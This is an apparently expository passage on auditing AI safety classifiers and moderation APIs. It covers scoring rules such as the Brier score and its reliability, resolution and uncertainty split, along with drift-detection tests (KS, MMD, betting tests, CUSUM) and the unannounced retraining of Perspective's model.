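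Rounding has little effect on the Brier score. Rounding a true probability to the nearest 0.1 increases the expected score by at most 0.05², or 0.0025.

The same model can do well on one rule and badly on the other. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an average Brier score of 0.127 over seven datasets, about half the 0.25 that a model would get by answering 0.5 every time. Its average log score was 1.69, more than twice the 0.69 for answering 0.5 every time, so some of its mistakes must have come with probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. That should concern a deployer that lets near-zero scores through without review, though it might not matter to one that only compares scores with a threshold of 0.5.

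### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The split follows from the expected-loss formula above. Group the inputs by score, and let group $k$ contain a share $w_k$ of the inputs, with score $s_k$ and harmful share $o_k$. The average loss in the group is

$$(s_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$$

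Let $\bar o$ be the harmful share overall. The average of $o_k(1-o_k)$ over the groups equals $\bar o(1-\bar o)$ minus the variance of the $o_k$, which gives

$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(s_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so despite the name a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in how often they are harmful, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on prevalence and is largest when half the inputs are harmful. In the example, 16% of the posts are harmful, so

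$$\text{reliability}=0.8(0.1-0.05)^2+0.2(0.9-0.6)^2=0.020$$

$$\text{resolution}=0.8(0.05-0.16)^2+0.2(0.6-0.16)^2=0.048$$

$$\text{uncertainty}=0.16\times0.84=0.134$$

The Brier score is 0.020 − 0.048 + 0.134, or 0.106.

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the same terms come from comparing three Brier scores. The API's scores have a Brier score of 0.106. If the deployer replaces them with the observed shares, 5% and 60%, the Brier score is 0.086. If it gives every post the overall share, 16%, the Brier score is 0.134. Reliability is 0.106 − 0.086 = 0.020, and resolution is 0.134 − 0.086 = 0.048. This method also avoids a problem with Murphy's formula. Real APIs' scores vary within each bin, and when an auditor uses bin averages in the formula, the three terms don't quite add up to the Brier score of the original scores.

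With few labels, the split makes recalibration look more useful than it is, because the observed shares are calculated from the same labels used to judge them. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* describes this as an over-optimistic estimate of what recalibration could achieve. With 200 labels in ten bins, chance can raise reliability by up to about 0.0125, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Fitting the recalibration on half the labels and scoring it on the other half removes most of the problem.

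The share of the Brier score that comes from miscalibration (its reliability term) varies a lot in practice. When Vidgen and colleagues recalibrated Perspective's scores, the Brier score fell from 0.25 to 0.06, so about three-quarters of the original score came from miscalibration. In *Gate AI* (2026), which tested a detector of attacks on language models, recalibration cut ECE by four-fifths, from 0.0081 to 0.0016, but cut the Brier score only from 0.0158 to 0.0153, so almost none of the original score came from miscalibration.

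### Finding out why the score got worse

Suppose the deployer labels another 1,000 posts in autumn and finds that the Brier score has risen from 0.106 to 0.122. Three different changes could cause this increase.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.106 | 0.086 |
| More harmful posts | 0.005 | 0.089 | 0.206 | 0.122 | 0.117 |
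| Weaker separation | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.134 | 0.122 | 0.096 |
| Scores on a new scale | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.122 | 0.086 |

Only the prevalence of harmful posts has changed, rising from 16% to 29%. The classifier still gives a score of 0.9 to 75% of harmful posts and 9.5% of harmless ones. Traffic has become harder to predict in the sense that a guess based on prevalence alone is wrong more often. Reliability has improved because the scores were too high in spring and the harmful share has since risen towards them.

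When the classifier separates harmful from harmless posts less well, prevalence is still 16%, but the number of harmful posts scoring 0.1 rises from 40 to 50, and only 110 score 0.9. Resolution has fallen, and as Zhu and Ebert note of weather forecasts, statistical correction can't restore it. Recalibration would lower the Brier score to 0.096, but not to the 0.086 that was possible in spring. The deployer would need to get a better classifier or send more posts to human reviewers.

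On the new scale, posts that used to score 0.1 now score 0.2, and 5% of them are harmful, as before. The classifier ranks posts as well as it did in spring. All of the increase is in the reliability term, and fitting a new calibration curve removes it.

A fall in resolution doesn't show whether the classifier or the traffic has changed, because resolution also falls when users move from open threats to hints.

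### When prevalence differs between the two dates

Raw Brier scores from different periods can mislead, as the row with more harmful posts shows. The score in that row got worse by 0.016 even though the classifier, its recall and its false positive rate stayed the same. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases.

Low prevalence makes raw Brier scores look flattering. If every request in the chatbot example from earlier sections had the average score of its band, the classifier's Brier score would be 0.017. That looks excellent beside 0.106, but answering 0.01 for every request would score 0.0099. The Brier skill score makes this visible by comparing the classifier with that constant answer:

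$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{B}{\bar o(1-\bar o)}$$

A perfect classifier gets 1, the constant answer gets 0, and anything worse than the constant answer gets a negative score. The chatbot classifier gets −0.72 before recalibration and 0.40 after. Its raw scores contained useful information, but they overstated harm so much that using them as probabilities was worse than giving the constant answer.

Skill scores don't make two dates fully comparable, though. In the example with 1,000 posts, the rise in prevalence to 29% lifts the skill score from 0.21 to 0.41, and the classifier is the same. (Skill scores are also generally improper, although Gneiting and Raftery note that for the Brier version the gain from misreporting vanishes as the number of forecasts grows.)

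Reweighting works better for this purpose. The auditor averages the loss separately for harmful and harmless posts, then combines the two averages at a fixed prevalence $\pi^*$:

$$B_{\pi^*}=\pi^*\,\overline{(1-s)^2}_{\text{harmful}}+(1-\pi^*)\,\overline{s^2}_{\text{harmless}}$$

In spring, the scoring rule averages 0.210 on harmful posts and 0.086 on harmless ones. Both averages are the same in autumn, although there are more harmful posts, so weighting them at a fixed prevalence of 16% gives 0.106 on both dates. If the reweighted score had changed, something would have changed within one of the classes.

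A reweighted score doesn't measure how well the probabilities fit the deployer's current traffic. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in medicine, where developers often train on a more balanced mix of patients than doctors see. Its method reweights the cases to the new prevalence and corrects each score by Bayes' rule, as in the previous section, before evaluating it. When the new prevalence is uncertain, the method averages over a plausible range.

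### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Let a miss cost $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm $C_{\text{fa}}$. Flagging an input that has probability $p$ of being harmful costs $(1-p)C_{\text{fa}}$ on average, and letting it through costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when $p$ is above

$$t^*=\frac{C_{\text{fa}}}{C_{\text{fa}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The deployer in the previous section considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is a calibrated probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%.

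A deployer that knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can skip scoring rules and add up its errors, weighted by severity. In the spring example, a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms. Flagging only the posts that scored 0.9 leaves 40 misses and 80 false alarms, for a total of 40 × 20 + 80 = 880. Flagging all 1,000 posts gives 840 false alarms and no misses, for a total of 840. The classifier has a positive skill score but is no use to this deployer, because even the low-scoring posts are harmful slightly more than 4.8% of the time, the rate above which flagging a post is better than leaving it.

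Most deployers are less sure how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and scoring rules can average over the possibilities. The Brier score is proportional to the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with the losses for misses and false alarms changing to match each threshold. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that this counts a threshold of 90% as much as one of 5%, even for someone who would only ever use one of them. The log score weights a threshold $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), so it puts more weight near 0 and 1. The extra weight near 0 makes it suit a deployer who worries about misses better than the Brier score does, but it gives the same emphasis to thresholds near 1, which this deployer would never choose.

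Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, restrict the average to a range of thresholds from $a$ to $b$. The auditor moves any score below $a$ up to $a$ and any score above $b$ down to $b$, does the same to the labels, and calculates

$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\left[\overline{(y-s_{[a,b]})^2}-\overline{(y-y_{[a,b]})^2}\right]$$

where the subscript marks the moved values. (The published formula omits the 2, which doesn't affect rankings.) Take a deployer whose threshold will lie between 2% and 10%. A harmless post gets flagged whether it scores 0.6 or 0.9, so the difference doesn't matter to this deployer, yet the ordinary Brier loss rises by 0.45. Moving a harmful post from 0.10 to 0.02 can turn a catch into a miss, and the ordinary Brier loss rises by only 0.15. The restricted score ignores the first difference and counts the second.

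Restricting the Brier score to a range of thresholds can reverse a ranking of models. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, where suggested treatment thresholds run from 1.66% to 3% risk. A model tuned for a 2% threshold had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the others (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its score restricted to the range doctors would use was about 18% better. Deployers of safety classifiers are in a similar position when misses do serious harm, although nobody seems to have run this comparison on safety classifiers.

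### Is the difference larger than chance?

When two classifiers score the same posts, the auditor should compare them post by post. Let $d_i$ be the first classifier's loss on post $i$ minus the second's. The estimated difference is the average $\bar d$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\bar d)=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the } d_i}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose a second classifier also returns only 0.1 and 0.9, and disagrees with the first on 100 of the 1,000 spring posts. The second classifier is on the right side of 0.5 for 62 of them and the wrong side for 38. Each disagreement changes the loss by 0.8, so the second classifier's Brier score is lower by (62 − 38) × 0.8/1,000, or 0.019. The standard error of this difference is 0.008 and the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.035, so the second classifier is probably better.

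If the auditor had treated the two sets of losses as independent samples, the standard error would have been 0.011 and the interval would have included zero. Pairing helps because both classifiers fail on many of the same posts, and those failures cancel out. (If several posts come from the same user or conversation, the auditor should add up their differences and treat the conversation as one unit. Otherwise the standard error will usually be too small.)

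The auditor can pair two dates only if the posts are the same. Resending the spring posts, or sending the autumn posts to both a dated snapshot and the newest version, tests for a model change but doesn't show whether the autumn posts are harder than the spring ones. For that the auditor has to compare different posts, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v_1}{n_1}+\frac{v_2}{n_2}}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the losses on the two dates. For spring and the autumn with weaker separation, this gives 0.012. The increase of 0.016 has a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.040, so 1,000 labels on each date aren't enough to show that anything got worse, let alone which of the three terms is responsible. An 80% chance of detecting an increase that size takes about 4,400 labels per date.

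### Scoring rules in published tests of safety classifiers

Few published studies score safety classifiers this way. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, and found proper scoring rules in fewer than 15% of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers. The tests of guard models that report these scores do so for a single point in time and mostly cover models with public weights. There appears to be no study that tracks a commercial moderation API's Brier score over time and splits the change into the three terms.

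In the broadest recent comparison, Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models, and their own had the lowest Brier score (0.085) and log score (0.33). Both scores depend on how well a model separates harmful from harmless items as well as on its calibration, though they describe lower values as a sign of better calibration. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had a worse ECE than Google's ShieldGemma-9B (13.8% against 11.9%) but a slightly better Brier score (0.113 against 0.119), most likely because it is better at ranking harmful items above harmless ones. One of the seven datasets contains only harmless prompts, and the averages are weak evidence of how any of these models would score at a deployer's own prevalence of harmful items.

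*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies the Brier score to language models that judge safety, and gives its three-part split. *ProbGuard* (2026) reports Brier scores for a guard model that predicts how risky a particular chatbot's reply to a prompt will be. The paper compares each prediction with a risk estimated from the chatbot's own output probabilities, instead of with a label of harmful or harmless. A Brier score of zero would mean that the guard model reproduces the estimates perfectly, including any errors, so these scores can't be compared with Brier scores based on human labels.

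## How can an auditor tell that the inputs have changed?

Scoring rules need labels, which people take time to supply, but inputs and scores are available immediately. A deployer can therefore check every day whether its traffic still resembles the traffic on which it last measured the classifier's accuracy. Statisticians call this check a two-sample test. The deployer measures how far apart a sample of old inputs and a sample of new ones are, then calculates how often two samples from the same source would differ by at least that much by chance. If the answer is less than 5% of the time, the deployer usually concludes that the traffic has changed.

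Every test in this section needs a sample of real traffic from both dates. A deployer has one if it kept its logs. An external auditor can at best use posts that a platform makes public, which leaves out private messages and anything the platform has already removed.

### Comparing the scores

The simplest test uses only the scores that the API returns. Let $F_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the share of old inputs that score $s$ or less, and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ the same share for new inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two:

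$$D = \sup_s \left|F_{\text{old}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s)\right|$$

Suppose 82% of 1,000 old inputs score 0.2 or less, compared with 74% of 1,000 new ones, and the gap is smaller at every other score. Then $D$, the largest gap, is 0.08. For samples of $n$ and $m$ inputs, a test at the 5% level detects a change when $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$, which is 0.061 here. If the inputs had not changed, a gap of at least 0.08 would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time.

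If the API returns a score for each of 13 categories, the deployer can run 13 tests and use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold among them, so each test needs a p-value below 0.38%. The gap in the example would still be significant. If the API returns only labels, or a few fixed values like AWS's six severity levels, the deployer can use a chi-squared test to compare how often each value occurs. Tied scores can also cause errors in the KS test. Leong found that the first version of that study's code overstated the gap when many scores were tied near 0, as safety scores often are.

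In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared tests of this kind on two collections of small images. They added noise to the new images, rotated them or removed some or all of one class, and recorded how often each test detected the change. With 1,000 new images, KS tests on an image classifier's scores detected 70% of the changes, and a chi-squared test on its labels detected 46%. The scores also did better than several ways of compressing the images, which is encouraging for an auditor who has only an API's output.

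When harm is rare, the share of inputs flagged can be a much more sensitive measure than the KS test. In the running example's label shift, prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%. Only 0.9% of the traffic has changed, so $D$ can't exceed 0.009, however differently harmful and harmless requests score. The KS test would need about 46,000 requests from each period for a gap of that size to count as a change. The share of requests flagged falls from 2.88% to 2.09%, and comparing the two shares gives an 80% chance of detecting the change with about 6,000 requests from each period. A deployer should run both tests, because the KS test covers the whole range of scores but is weak at the ends of that range.

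### Comparing the texts

Very different texts can get the same score. If users adopt a code that the classifier doesn't recognise, the new harmful requests score near zero and look like additional harmless ones. To detect this, the deployer has to compare the texts themselves, usually through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. The API doesn't return the classifier's internal embeddings, so the deployer needs to download a separate embedding model and keep it at one version. Changes to the provider's model can't affect these embeddings. If the scores shift and the embeddings don't, the deployer has reason to suspect that the provider changed the classifier, and can check by resending old inputs.

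Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings by their average similarity. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) credits this test to Gretton and colleagues and gives the usual estimate from $n$ old inputs $x_i$ and $m$ new inputs $y_j$:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i\neq i'} k(x_i,x_{i'})}{n(n-1)} + \frac{\sum_{j\neq j'} k(y_j,y_{j'})}{m(m-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)}{nm}$$

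The kernel $k$ measures the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Rabanser and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between inputs. If the average similarity is 0.62 among old inputs, 0.58 among new ones and 0.55 between an old and a new one, the estimate is 0.62 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) notes that with a kernel like this one, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

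To decide whether 0.10 is larger than chance would produce, the deployer pools the inputs, shuffles the "old" and "new" labels, and recalculates the estimate, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled estimates are as large as the real one, the test detects a change. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 inputs have about two million pairs, and two full weeks of the chatbot's traffic have 20 billion.

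The deployer can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If the traffic hasn't changed, the test accuracy should be about 50%, and a binomial test shows whether it is higher than chance would explain. An accuracy of 55% on 1,000 held-out inputs is very unlikely to be chance. Testing on held-out inputs is essential because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the classifier can overfit. When Leong trained such a classifier on two random samples of the same harmless prompts, it was 94% accurate on its training data, but its AUC on held-out data was 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

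In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, this method performed poorly with 100 or fewer new images but caught up as the sample grew. Unlike a single statistic, it also lets the deployer see what has changed by reading the inputs that the trained classifier most confidently labels as new.

The table shows the tests applied to the three shifts from the running example, assuming ideal embeddings and an API that scores harmless requests the same way in Portuguese and English.

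| | Recall | Precision | Largest possible KS gap | Share flagged | Best accuracy at telling old from new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 31% | | 2.88% | |
| Half in Portuguese | 75% | 27% | 0.005 | 2.73% | 75% |
| Prevalence 0.1% | 90% | 4% | 0.009 | 2.09% | 50.5% |
| Betting tips now harmful | 61% | 32% | 0 | 2.88% | 50% |

The switch to Portuguese is obvious from the embeddings, and 100 held-out requests would reveal it. It barely shows in the scores, because only harmful requests in Portuguese get different scores, and they make up 0.5% of traffic. For the fall in prevalence, the flagged share is the most useful signal and embeddings are nearly useless, because an accuracy of 50.5% is hard to distinguish from guessing without tens of thousands of held-out inputs. MMD has the same weakness, because if a share $\varepsilon$ of the traffic is replaced, MMD² is $\varepsilon^2$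 times what it would be if all of it were replaced. A 1% change therefore leaves one ten-thousandth of the signal. None of the tests can detect the new policy on betting tips.

Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar loss of sensitivity in practice. With 1,000 new images, their best test detected 84% of changes that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one in ten images.

### Testing every day

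A 5% test on unchanged traffic raises a false alarm on one day in 20. If a deployer runs it daily and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm within 30 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

The daily tests aren't fully independent, because they all use the same reference sample, so the real figure will usually be somewhat lower. The deployer could divide the 5% by 30, but it would then have to decide in advance when to stop monitoring, which has no natural end.

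Betting tests avoid this problem. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) describes the principle as a game. A player starts with a capital of 1. Before each new input $Z_t$ arrives, the player chooses what fraction $\lambda_t$ of the capital to stake and a payoff function $f_t$, which never falls below −1 and averages zero if nothing has changed. The capital then becomes

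$$K_t = K_{t-1}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t f_t(Z_t)\bigr)$$

If the traffic is unchanged, the game is fair and the player can't expect to make money. A large capital is therefore evidence of a change. Ville's inequality, as *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) gives it, limits how often a fair game can produce one:

$$P\left(\sup_t K_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

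For $\alpha$ = 5%, the deployer raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20. If the traffic hasn't changed, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, whether the deployer checks once a month or after every input. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods with this property, which stay valid no matter when or why the analyst stops.

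For example, an auditor can bet 20% of the capital that each new input will score above the median of the reference traffic. The capital then grows by a fifth after a right guess and shrinks by a fifth after a wrong one. If nothing has changed, half of all new inputs will score above the median. If 60% now do, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.02 per input on average, and the capital grows from 1 to 20 after about 150 inputs.

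A larger stake doesn't necessarily detect a shift sooner. At a stake of 50%, the capital in this example would shrink over time even though the shift is real, and *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022) also warns about this risk. Practical tests therefore adjust the stake as evidence comes in. The test in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) also learns what to bet on. It uses earlier inputs to estimate the function that best separates old inputs from new ones, as measured by MMD, and bets on that function for the next input.

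The player must place each bet before seeing the input. An intermediate version of Leong's code let each input influence the bet on it, and it raised a false alarm in 40% of 500-step runs on fair coin flips, compared with 0.7% after the correction. None of the reported results used the intermediate version. The guarantee also assumes that the deployer knows the old traffic exactly. In Leong's simulations of a 5% test, false alarms stayed below 1% when the true average score was known, but reached 4.5% for one classifier when the test estimated the average from 500 scores.

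A confidence sequence uses the same mathematics for estimation. It gives an updated range after every input, and with 95% probability all of the ranges contain the true value. A deployer could use one to track the share of requests flagged and raise an alarm when the range no longer includes last quarter's share. With ordinary 95% intervals, one of the daily ranges would eventually exclude the true share by chance. The ranges in a confidence sequence are wider, though, and for one common type they are at least about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary interval from the same data.

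### Small changes that last

A betting test with a fixed stake can be slow when a change comes late. On unchanged traffic, the 20% stake in the example loses about 2% per input. After 1,000 such inputs the capital is tiny, and once the shift begins it takes over 1,100 more to recover and reach 20. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method avoids this by never letting past calm count against a change:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

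Here $z_t$ is the latest measurement, in standard deviations above its usual level, and $k$ is an allowance, often 0.5. The sum rises when measurements are repeatedly higher than usual, falls back towards zero when they aren't, and triggers an alarm when it passes a level $h$. A second sum, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, detects decreases.

Suppose the daily share of flagged requests rises by one standard deviation and stays there. For the chatbot, with about 14,000 requests a day, that is a rise from 2.88% to 3.02%. With $k$ = 0.5 and $h$ = 5, CUSUM detects the rise after about 10 days on average and raises a false alarm about once in 930 days. Testing each day separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 52 days. Unlike a betting test, CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so the deployer chooses $h$ based on how often it can tolerate one.

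### Detection in streams of safety scores

Leong ran the most detailed test of these methods on four safety classifiers with public weights: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two smaller classifiers built on Microsoft's DeBERTa. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the run. To account for repeated checks, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those values.

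The shifted prompts were of five kinds: harmful prompts paraphrased by GPT-4o, prompts in Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, jailbreaks (prompts that people wrote to get around a chatbot's safeguards) from public collections, and harmful prompts with a machine-generated suffix. Four classifiers, five shifts, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions make 800 runs.

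The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counted a run as a validated detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift produced none. Of the runs, 694 (86.8%) met this test, and the other 106 all failed it because of false alarms. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 inputs. The table gives the delay for each combination, averaged over both window sizes, and the share of unshifted streams that set off an alarm.

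| | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Suffix | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

Detection delays differ by a factor of four, and the shift that is hardest to detect with DeBERTa is the easiest to detect with Llama Guard. A deployer that changes providers therefore can't assume that its old alarm settings will work as well.

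Even at these rates, false alarms could be frequent, because each rate applies to a stream of only 500 inputs. The chatbot in the running example receives that many about 29 times a day. If each batch of 500 carried an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the deployer would have at least one on 44% of days. With a 9.5% chance, that would rise to 94% of days. Leong also drew the unshifted streams from the same pool of prompts used to set the alarm levels, so the rates on new harmless traffic could be higher.

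Mixed traffic raised the KS monitor's false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4% in Leong's test, which used DeBERTa to score 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including ordinary chat, code and creative writing. The rate rose because harmless text from different sources gets different scores, and the KS test detects any difference. Resetting the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. A deployer should set its alarm level on its own traffic and include everything that varies normally, such as weekends and school holidays. Requests from the same conversation also resemble each other, so sampling across separate conversations is better.

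The mean delay of 40 inputs applies when every input after a certain point is new. When Leong instead simulated shifted scores mixed steadily among normal ones, the KS monitor with a window of 100 needed 20% of scores to be shifted to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM needed only 4%, though it took about 930 inputs. At 12%, CUSUM detected the change in every stream after an average of 88 inputs, while the KS monitor detected it in 55% of streams after an average of 1,421.

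The KS monitor fails at low contamination because it uses only the scores in its current window. If 4% of inputs change, the true gap between the score distributions is at most 0.04. With a window of 100 scores, even a single test at the 5% level needs an observed gap of at least 0.14 to detect a change, so the monitor detects the change only if enough changed inputs happen to fall in the same window. CUSUM avoids this problem by adding up small excesses over time.

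This contrast is plausible in theory, but Leong's evidence for it is weak. The simulation drew scores from a bell curve fitted to one classifier, used 20 shifted streams per contamination level, and started each monitor at the moment the shift began. On mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate was almost 100% in one run and 6.6% in another run of the same experiment, and Leong could not reconcile the two. In the running example, harmful requests make up 1% of traffic, so 4% contamination is four times their total share. If they doubled to 2%, the change would be smaller than any in the simulation.

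Leong also compared the KS monitor with a betting test on 120 streams, and both detected every shift. An earlier version of the paper reported that the betting test had an advantage for weak shifts, but that comparison used a reference sample of 500 scores for the betting test and only 100 for the KS monitor. With reference samples of equal size, the KS monitor took an average of 27.5 inputs to detect a shift, compared with 35.7 for the betting test. Any deployer that has the logs can easily improve its monitoring by using a larger reference sample.

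A related design, the scan martingale, starts a new bet at every input so that a long calm period does not hurt later detection. It kept false alarms at or below 1% for all four classifiers without separate tuning, but it missed many weak shifts. In a simulation where contamination rose gradually to 20%, it detected the shift in 13% of the streams for Llama Guard, while the KS monitor detected it in 97%.

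These results give little indication of how fast a deployer would notice a real change. The reference prompts were all harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed greatly. Leong acknowledges that the experiment detects a constructed change in scores and not a loss of accuracy. Some test inputs were also flawed. They included GPT-4o's refusals to paraphrase some of the harmful prompts, and the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left 200 of the 300 long texts with only their harmless wrapping. The paper is a single-author preprint, its 800 runs were cut down from a planned 3,600, and its latest version lists nineteen corrections. However, when Leong fixed the error with tied scores and reran all 800, the detection rate moved only from 86.6% to 86.8%.

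### Shifts confined to particular harms

A change can be large within one kind of harm but too small to detect across all traffic. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. They compared the new comments with a reference sample in several ways, each with its own alarm threshold.

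| | Change | Alarm level | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts (sequences of characters) | 0.078 | 0.30 | No |
| Average toxicity score | −0.001 | 0.03 | No |
| Average uncertainty of the scores | +0.007 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of comments that attack an identity group | +0.033 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Share of comments that are toxic but missed | +0.012 | 0.005 | Yes |

Attacks on identity groups became more common and the classifier missed more toxic comments, but its average score hardly changed. A deployer that monitored only that average would not have noticed either problem.

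The loss was modest, though. The published figures imply that about half of the 2017 comments were toxic. If the same was true of the reference sample, recall fell from about 87% to 84.5%. The lack of an alarm from the text comparison is also weak evidence, because Xin and colleagues set its alarm level high, by judgement. They also tested a classifier trained on one dataset against DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The distance between the texts was 0.280, still below the alarm level, even though recall fell to 71%. The average score and uncertainty did raise alarms in that test.

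The two measures that worked on Civil Comments both depend on human annotators, who had marked which comments attacked an identity group and which were toxic. A deployer has no such labels for live traffic. Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes, but they ran all their experiments on existing datasets and didn't test these substitutes.

Without labels, a deployer can at least test parts of its traffic separately, such as comments that mention a religion or requests about medicines. If the change is confined to a part that makes up 5% of traffic, MMD² within that part is 400 times as large as in the traffic as a whole. The sample is 20 times smaller, but the separate test is usually still better at detecting a change this concentrated. The deployer has to guess in advance which parts to watch, and each additional test requires a stricter alarm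 level.

### A detected shift is not a loss of accuracy

On Civil Comments, accuracy fell, but the scores did not show it. Rabanser and colleagues found the opposite with COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They trained a classifier on views from one half of the rotation and gave it views from the other half. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because people had written the 6s slightly differently. With enough data, a test will detect differences that have no effect on accuracy.

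An alarm is therefore a reason to label some inputs, and the classifier trained to tell old from new can help choose them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that it most confidently calls new and checking how many the original classifier gets right. In their experiments this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were inputs in the sample. For a chatbot that has opened in Brazil, the method would pick out requests in Portuguese. But accuracy on the most unusual inputs isn't accuracy on all traffic, and since most of those requests are harmless, the deployer would still need the stratified sampling described earlier to estimate recall on them. (Estimating accuracy from the shift itself, with few labels or none, takes further assumptions about what kind of shift it is.)

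A deployer also can't wait for an alarm before labelling anything, because a policy change like the one on betting tips would never trigger the alarm.

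## How can an auditor tell that the provider has changed the model?

An auditor can detect a model change by resending old inputs and comparing the new scores with the old ones. This requires scores from before the change, but not correct labels. Comparing scores from different dates without this check can lead to errors, as it has with Google's Perspective API.

### How Perspective's scores changed

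Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017. In their 2026 review of Perspective's use in research, Hartmann and colleagues write that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a changelog or letting users stay on an older version. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain, since slurs and coded language change. It announced some updates in an online group but warned there that it couldn't notify users of every one.

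*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how Perspective's scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether a language model continues them with toxic text. The original scores date from before September 2020, and the paper compares them with new scores from February 2023. About 10,000 prompts that used to score above 0.5 no longer did, while only 232 moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, although its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

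Many of the new scores look more accurate. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about IoT products fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose for some prompts with unusual compound swear words, in one case from 0.11 to 0.89. These are among the most extreme changes, so they aren't a fair sample, but they suggest that retraining fixed some real errors. Retraining also made scores from 2020 and 2023 impossible to compare.

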